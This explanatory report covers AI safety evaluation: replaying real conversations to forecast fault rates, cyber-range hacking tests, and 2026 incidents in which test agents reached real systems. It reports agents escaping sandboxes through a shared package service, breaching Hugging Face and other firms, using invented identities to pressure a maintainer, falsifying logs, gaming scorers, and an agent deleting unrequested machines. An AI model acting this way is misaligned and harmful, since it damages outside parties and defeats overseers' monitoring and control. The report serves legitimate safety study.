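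For their main examples, Lynch and colleagues chose runs in which the model didn't say it was in a test. They accept that it may still have recognised the test without saying so. In 11 of 20 runs of another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment it had objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference.

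The researchers describe their failure rates as rough. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still fail up to 14% of the time in the same scenario. They also searched for failures mainly in a few models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for its weak points.

OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae. Developers can replay a real conversation instead of inventing one, but a simulated tool that gives inconsistent answers can still reveal the test.

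## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A developer can take a real conversation between a user and an older model and have a new model write the next reply. Nobody receives that reply, so a bad one can't hurt anyone. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced a method of this kind, called Deployment Simulation. It is meant to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release, which invented scenarios can't do.

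### From an old conversation to a forecast

The full method is set out by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the current model's reply.
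2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Researchers write grading instructions for each fault and freeze them. Another model then grades every reply. If it finds a fault in 260 of 100,000 replies, the forecast for that fault is 0.26%.
5. After release, researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

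The fifth step is the most valuable because it can show that a forecast was wrong. Waymo would have needed a comparison like this to validate its simulator.

The replay stops after one reply because the real user isn't there to respond. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, so the replay can't show how the conversation would have gone if the candidate had, for example, steered a distressed user towards help at the start.

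### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, sessions with Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of real use.

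The researchers tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, made by replaying GPT-5.2 conversations. All figures are faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
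| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts are very accurate. For example, lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the replay predicted. But fabricated facts became more common, although the replay predicted they would halve.

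OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. OpenAI adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance only for GPT-5.4, filing the forecasts and scoring rules in a public registry so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. For the earlier models, they ran the replay after the real rates were known.

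Even for GPT-5.4, the published forecasts were revised after the model's release. The team filed its first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The researchers therefore still couldn't fit their forecasts to the outcomes, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the revision.

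### What the forecasts had to beat

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than a simpler guess. The simplest guess is that each fault will stay as common as it was with the previous model. In the rates published for GPT-5.4, this guess and the replay both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5, but the guess's worst error is about a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the replay.

Williams and colleagues predicted that the replay would beat the no-change guess, but their registered test didn't support this. The replay was closer than the guess for 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average. It did better on faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for eight of 11.

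The other comparison was with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses scores on this set in its launch decisions. The forecasts filed before release didn't beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin, but the revised forecasts did. The team then corrected an error in the rates it had calculated from the challenging prompts, which left the result only just significant (*p* = 0.047). To their credit, Williams and colleagues published all three versions, and they say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation because they had seen the outcomes by then.

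OpenAI's most quoted figures show how often each method correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common. The replay was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for challenging prompts. These figures cover only harmful content and faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% without either restriction.

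The restriction to large changes is reasonable for judging the method, since the direction of a tiny change may be noise. But a developer can't apply that restriction before release, when nobody knows which rates will change. With the small changes included, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases (74%), and challenging prompts did so in 16 (59%).

Three of the six wrong predictions from challenging prompts were about extremism, where the old and new models both had a failure rate of zero, so the test predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The replay got all four right and challenging prompts got two right. This is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to establish a success rate.

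### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, a fault OpenAI hadn't thought to test for. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

When Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated audit found the fault, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, because nobody had to imagine the fault first. The old conversations didn't need to contain an example of it either, since the new model produced it by itself. But the audit found only one fairly common fault, which the researchers already knew existed, and they call this limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

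The same fault then caused the largest forecasting error. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. A manager reading the forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved, when it had become three times as common as with GPT-5.2.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of fault. The researchers calculate that this rules out any new kind more common than about one in 35,000, if the audit detects every kind of fault that occurs at least ten times. That assumption may be optimistic. In a related test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), researchers deleted the description of each known fault from the instructions for the model that monitors coding agents. The monitor still gave 95% of serious cases at least a moderate score, but rated fewer than half of them serious. At the time, human reviewers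 mainly read the cases rated serious or worse.

### Imperfect simulation and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 in the simulator on two sets of conversations.

To measure the simulation's error, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the fault rates with those in real use. The model and the conversations were the same, so apart from chance, any difference had to come from the simulation. To measure the effect of changed conversations, they compared this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations. Only the conversations differed between the two replays.

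Suppose a fault appears 10 times per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.4 replays the old conversations, 12 times when it replays conversations from its own deployment, and 30 times in real use. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the simulation for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to a total error of 3. One error can also raise the estimate while the other lowers it, so that they partly cancel, and an accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

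The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging for OpenAI because software problems are easier to fix than errors in predicting what users will do.

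However, the four models were successive versions of the same product. If a new model could pay bills, the old conversations would contain few requests to pay one, and improving the simulator would not supply them. The rate of a typical fault often changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time. Williams and colleagues now think replaying only the most recent conversations might work better.

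### Whether models can recognise a replay

Replayed conversations largely avoid evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as real or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

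In a separate check of GPT-5.2's reasoning as it wrote its replies, metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of conventional alignment tests. The rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

A commenter on the forum version of OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests why the replays scored slightly lower than real use. Tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspicious, and these may happen less often in a simple replay.

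Models rarely recognize a replay as a test because it consists mostly of ordinary requests. Those requests also rarely give a model a reason to blackmail someone, so developers still need invented scenarios to test how it behaves when it has such a reason.

### Replaying agent sessions

A coding agent is much harder to replay than a chatbot, because it may run hundreds of commands in a session and each result affects what it does next. If the candidate sends its commands to live systems, it could delete real data during the test. If it has no working tools, the replay soon stops resembling the original session.

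OpenAI's solution is to have a second model imitate the tools. When the candidate runs a command, the second model writes the result that the command would probably have produced. To make its answers realistic, the researchers gave it:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
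- a database of real commands and their results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

They tested this by using GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

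This result is impressive, but it depends on the judge. The researchers improved the simulator over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, though they also strengthened the judge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was both the candidate and the judge, the simulated ending fooled it only 42% of the time.

A plausible result can also be wrong. If the simulated tool reports that a backup succeeded when the real one would have failed, the agent may delete the original files, and the judge may not notice the error. A better check is whether a replay reproduces known fault rates. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4, the rates were close to the real ones, though only just within the margin of error.

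*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a less complete simulation that the digital bank Nubank uses to test its customer service agents before release. The conversations are simulated, and any tool that could change a customer's records returns an invented response in the correct format. These tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting, but they don't cover delays, lasting changes to records or the behaviour of the bank's other systems.

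### A version for outside auditors

Outside auditors can't repeat OpenAI's test because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people donated in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models.

The researchers replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations through recent OpenAI models. In the full paper, the resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have less of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for spotting large differences but too weak for choosing between two similar models.

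Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average error for misalignment faults rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reasoning mattered more for some faults than others. For example, a model that conceals its uncertainty may express it only in its private reasoning.

WildChat is much worse for agent-related faults, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, with errors about 37 times as large as for other faults. About two-thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so there are few long tasks for a model to misreport.

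Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, for the 11 models that appeared in both. But a model from OpenAI graded all the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's other models. Repeating the comparison with a different OpenAI model as the grader changed little, but that model could have the same bias.

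OpenAI could measure WildChat's errors only because it had private data to compare with. Nobody can say whether the average error would also be about 2.4 times for models from other companies, such as Google or Anthropic, until those companies make the same comparison.

### A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations

Suppose that a new model has a dangerous fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, and its developer replays one million. The expected number of cases is 0.1. The probability of seeing at least one is

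1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095.

The fault will therefore not appear in the replay about nine times out of ten. If people then have 100 million conversations with the model each week, the fault will occur about ten times a week.

Suppose a fault occurs once in ten million replays. If a developer runs a million replays and finds no case, the rule of three lets them rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. They would need 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

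The grader also has to detect the fault when it appears. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a million replies will produce about ten false alarms, and a person will have to find the real case among them. Even a much larger replay would help little if the grader's mistakes outnumbered the faults.

Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, in which researchers replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong. That would help with rare faults in known kinds of conversation. But if a new feature causes a fault, old conversations may never trigger it, however the researchers choose them.

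### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI developed this method, tested it on its own models, used its own models as graders, and controls the data. No outside group appears to have checked the forecasts. Using the same graders before and after release also hides some errors. If a grader misses half of all lies in both the replay and real use, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high.

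Later releases should have provided more tests of the method, but the first opportunity was lost. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI used replays to estimate the model's fault rates and called the method "still experimental". The replay suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected a false alarm caused by removing personal details from the conversations, and promised to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objected that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its test has to assume the worst in the meantime.

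In July, OpenAI said that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards. Improving the simulation was sensible, but OpenAI could have kept the old graders and filters and rerun them after release. Without that comparison, the GPT-5.5 forecasts were no better evidence of how the model would behave in real use than an ordinary test score.

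The improved simulator seems more accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared its replay with one through GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It didn't adjust for testing many faults at once, so one or two of the predicted changes could easily be noise.

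The best later evidence comes from coding agents. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when its employees used the model. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking.

The simulation usefully predicted a rise in a serious fault, but it wasn't a clean forecast because some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation therefore drew partly on the kind of use it was meant to predict. OpenAI also measured the real rise with its own monitor, on its own staff, and cautions that outside customers may use the model differently.

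## Mock targets for hacking tests and the real systems they reached

When OpenAI replayed coding sessions, a second model made up the results of the agent's commands. This doesn't work well for hacking tests, because a break-in depends on software details that a model can't reliably guess. Evaluators instead build a *cyber range*, an imitation network of working computers with planted weaknesses and no real data. As long as a model stays inside the range, it can attack the computers there without harming anyone.

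In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that agents in their hacking tests had been attacking real systems.

### A 32-step attack on an invented company

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. A real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether a model could complete a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. People would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

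AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, so a model that gets halfway earns partial credit. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure either rate well, since three successes are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two versions. Scores were still rising at the token limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might do better.

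In other respects, the range makes the attack too easy. It has no defenders and lacks security tools that real companies often use. Models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a clumsy attack scores as well as a stealthy one. AISI also gives the model network access at the start, while a real attacker would have to obtain it. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

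A model that can't take over this undefended network, even with plenty of time and its safeguards off, will probably struggle against a defended one. But evaluators have to check where it failed. Mythos Preview initially failed a second AISI range, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence of how well it could attack that equipment. The later version completed that range too.

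Now that models can finish these ranges, AISI needs harder ones to tell the best models apart. It plans to add active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident happened during ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work in its own sandbox, with no access to the internet or to other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents used it to leave each other messages and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

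Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened next. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

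The agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process data for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also misused an account or software belonging to customers of two other companies and broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

Many of these agents couldn't solve their tasks in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, while OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

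Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't recognise its agents' role until 20 July, when it investigated an alert about other activity and found stolen Hugging Face credentials.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded the package service, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again.

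### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April.

All six were capture-the-flag challenges in an environment run by Irregular, a contractor. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The companies and the flag were fictional, but Claude did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

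In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, including one at a security company whose credentials it then stole. An internal research model broke into a third company's application after failing to reach its intended target.

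Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day and found the three incidents the next day. The two organisations it managed to contact before publishing had noticed nothing. The problem occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a trial of a few thousand runs would probably have missed it. A review of network connections could have found it before the first run.

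### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't need to escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

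During a test on a mock range, one agent tried to infect a real open-source project with malicious code. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

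The behaviour began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's general security monitoring flagged suspicious outgoing traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been monitoring the agents' actions as they happened.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

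### Did the agents think the targets were part of the test?

The answer differs from case to case.

| Agents | What their reasoning showed | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's test | In all four runs, they eventually recognised that the system was real; in two, they decided it must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | It considered that the internet might be real, then convinced itself that it wasn't | Published the package |
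| Internal model, in Anthropic's test | It treated the targets as simulated until late in the run, then concluded that one was real | Stopped |
| OpenAI's agents | They often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds | Almost always continued |
| AISI's agents | The evidence is mixed, and AISI is still analysing it | Continued |

Mythos 5 made the clearest mistake. It reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that they were staged. This false belief that it was in a test made it willing to do harm, although models that recognise a test may behave better in it.

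Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence in the agents' written reasoning that OpenAI's models knew they were hacking, contrary to a July report in Fortune (2026). One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another refused to join the attack, and a third dropped a plan to email the owner of a private data set after a fellow agent objected. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the transcripts they checked that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task.

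The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were running that model. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. Still, the agents' explicit statements are hard to reconcile with an innocent misunderstanding.

Anthropic argues that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the instructions misled the models. This reasonably defends how each run began, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing after it recognised that the company was real. Only Anthropic's newest model stopped, which Anthropic sees as a possible sign of progress. But the three models faced different tasks, and Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, took most of the out-of-scope actions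 in AISI's runs.

### More realism needs stronger isolation

A robot vacuum can stand in for a car because it is too weak to do much damage. A hacking test, by contrast, runs the real model, often without its usual safeguards, in a mock environment, so the test is harmless only if that environment is successfully isolated from real systems.

Many choices that improve the evidence also make a failure of isolation more dangerous. Evaluators switch off a model's filters to learn what it could do without them, but Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Internet access lets agents work as a human attacker would, but it also lets them attack real people. Long runs matter because scores on AISI's range keep rising with more tokens, but OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

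Convincing details can also mislead a model that is trying to behave well. Anthropic points out that ranges often contain realistic-looking companies, so an agent that finds a real one may have no obvious reason to stop. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had listed which systems were in scope. Evaluators should include that list because it takes almost no effort. But it can't replace isolation, since OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw and looked for ways around those instructions.

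Evaluators can also remove impossible tasks, which would improve the measurement and take away a common reason for agents to look for a way out. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some of the unsolved tasks may just be very hard, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. In AISI's runs, however, some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

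A range can be realistic without a live connection. Evaluators could give agents a local copy of a code-sharing site, with simulated maintainers who approve or reject their changes. Such copies will always be incomplete, and the services that provide them also need to be isolated. OpenAI's package service supplied public software without direct internet access, and the agents used that service to get out of the test environment.

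### What the testers changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and removed the package service from the test environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack. It now requires risky code to run inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw shouldn't allow an escape.

OpenAI has also expanded automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. This change is important because in June staff had an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement with hindsight.

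The monitoring also depends on accurate records. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they received. These were small, obvious experiments by the agents, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler changes.

Anthropic said it would monitor test transcripts continuously and check its contractors' systems more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved within its rules. The Decoder reports that both organisations planned independent reviews by METR, which has called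 on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by outsiders.

### Safety cases for training runs

Some of this behaviour began in training, so testing the finished model more carefully would not have prevented all of it. In May, an agent in a training run couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to break into the package service. Other agents soon began leaving each other messages there. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools they weren't supposed to have, and that in one run this behaviour became more common as training went on.

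A developer could therefore write a safety case before a training run starts, much as a car maker must before selling a driverless car. The developer would have to argue that the isolation will hold and that staff will notice and stop an escape attempt in time. To support this, it could have its best existing model attack the sandbox. OpenAI is developing tools to do this regularly. The developer could also stage an escape without warning the on-call staff and measure how long they take to shut the run down.

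The model that the safety case must cover doesn't exist yet. Even if today's model can't escape, a more capable one might be able to by the end of training. The safety case would therefore need to specify when to repeat the tests during training and which events would stop the run, such as any unauthorised connection to the internet. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. Such a rule would have required the team to stop the work about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

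## When a proxy result can replace the real test

An unauthorised internet connection may do no harm by itself, but it is a reason to stop a training run because something worse could follow. Most of the tests described so far rely on this kind of prediction, and medical researchers have decades of experience with such predictions failing.

### The heart drugs

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that such irregular beats are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of death from heart complications. Doctors therefore hoped to save lives by suppressing them. The FDA approved three drugs that suppressed the beats (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs, although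 nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths. The researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, and later found that a third drug, moricizine, also increased the risk of death.

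Every patient in the comparison had responded well by the surrogate measure, yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Tracking milder problems would not have revealed the danger either, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

Fleming and DeMets describe several ways a surrogate can mislead. The extra beats might be a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, or they might cause only some of the deaths. A drug can also affect survival in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. They give most weight to a drug's unintended effects that are unrelated to the disease. A change to a medical chatbot could fail in the same way if it raised the chatbot's exam score but made its replies so long that patients missed the advice.

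### Why correlation across patients isn't enough

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for calling a measure a surrogate. The measure has to capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

In other words, patients with the same surrogate reading must fare the same whether or not they took the drug. The heart drugs can't have met this condition. If the number of extra beats had accounted for the drugs' whole effect on survival, the treated patients should have died less often.

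Baker and Kramer (2003) use a graph in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* to show that a measure can track the outcome perfectly across patients and still fail this test. Suppose each extra heartbeat per hour adds exactly 0.5 percentage points to a patient's risk of death without a drug, and exactly 2 points with it. The correlation is perfect within each group, but if the drug cuts the average from ten extra beats per hour to four, the average risk rises from 5% to 8%.

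The slope can change when a treatment removes mostly harmless cases. In one trial, men who took the drug finasteride had fewer prostate cancers than men on a placebo, but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade. A developer who trains a model to avoid common faults could get a similar result, with fewer faults overall but a larger share of them dangerous.

Researchers who want to use a surrogate therefore check across many past trials whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on the outcome. This relationship is called trial-level surrogacy. The checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls for evidence of it in addition to a correlation across patients, and *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes such evidence as the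 most important for deciding which treatments to fund.

The past trials also need to have tested similar treatments. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and similar events. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but Baker and Kramer note that it increased cardiac events in a randomized trial.

### A rule for releasing AI products

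Software companies face a lower-stakes version of this problem. Before they release a change to everyone, they can run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users. A/B tests take time, so companies would like to rely on offline tests, which don't involve users. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify works out when offline tests are enough and distinguishes four kinds of validity.

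| Kind of validity | What testers compare | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Individual replies | Whether the automated judge agrees with people |
| Cross-system | Different models | Whether the test ranks models as people do |
| Unit-level | Users within one experiment | Whether the score meets Prentice's criterion |
| Trial-level | Past changes to the product | Whether changes that raised the score also helped users |

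Companies usually check the first two, but the decision to release a change depends on the last. Even meeting Prentice's criterion doesn't guarantee the last. In one of Schultzberg's mathematical examples, the score accounts for the whole effect on users in every experiment, but a higher score helps users in half the experiments and hurts them in the other half. A team that knows only that its change raises the score therefore has no evidence about whether the change helps users.

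If trial-level surrogacy holds, the team can ship a change without a live test when the probability that it has no real benefit is below a chosen limit. The team can drop the change when the probability of a real benefit is below the same limit, and run an A/B test in all other cases.

Schultzberg's running example is an AI agent for customer support. The offline score is the share of sample replies that resolve a customer's request within company policy, according to an automated judge. The live outcome is the share of requests that the agent really resolves, without handing over to a person or hearing from the customer again within seven days. The example assumes these figures for the company's changes, in percentage points:

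- The true offline gain averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2.
- The live gain averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- The squared correlation between the two is 0.6.
- The measured offline gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

The covariance of the two gains is √0.6 × 2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.465, and the variance of the measured offline gain is 2² + 1² = 5. Each extra point offline therefore predicts 0.465/5 ≈ 0.093 points live. For a measured offline gain of *x*, the predicted live gain is

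0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5),

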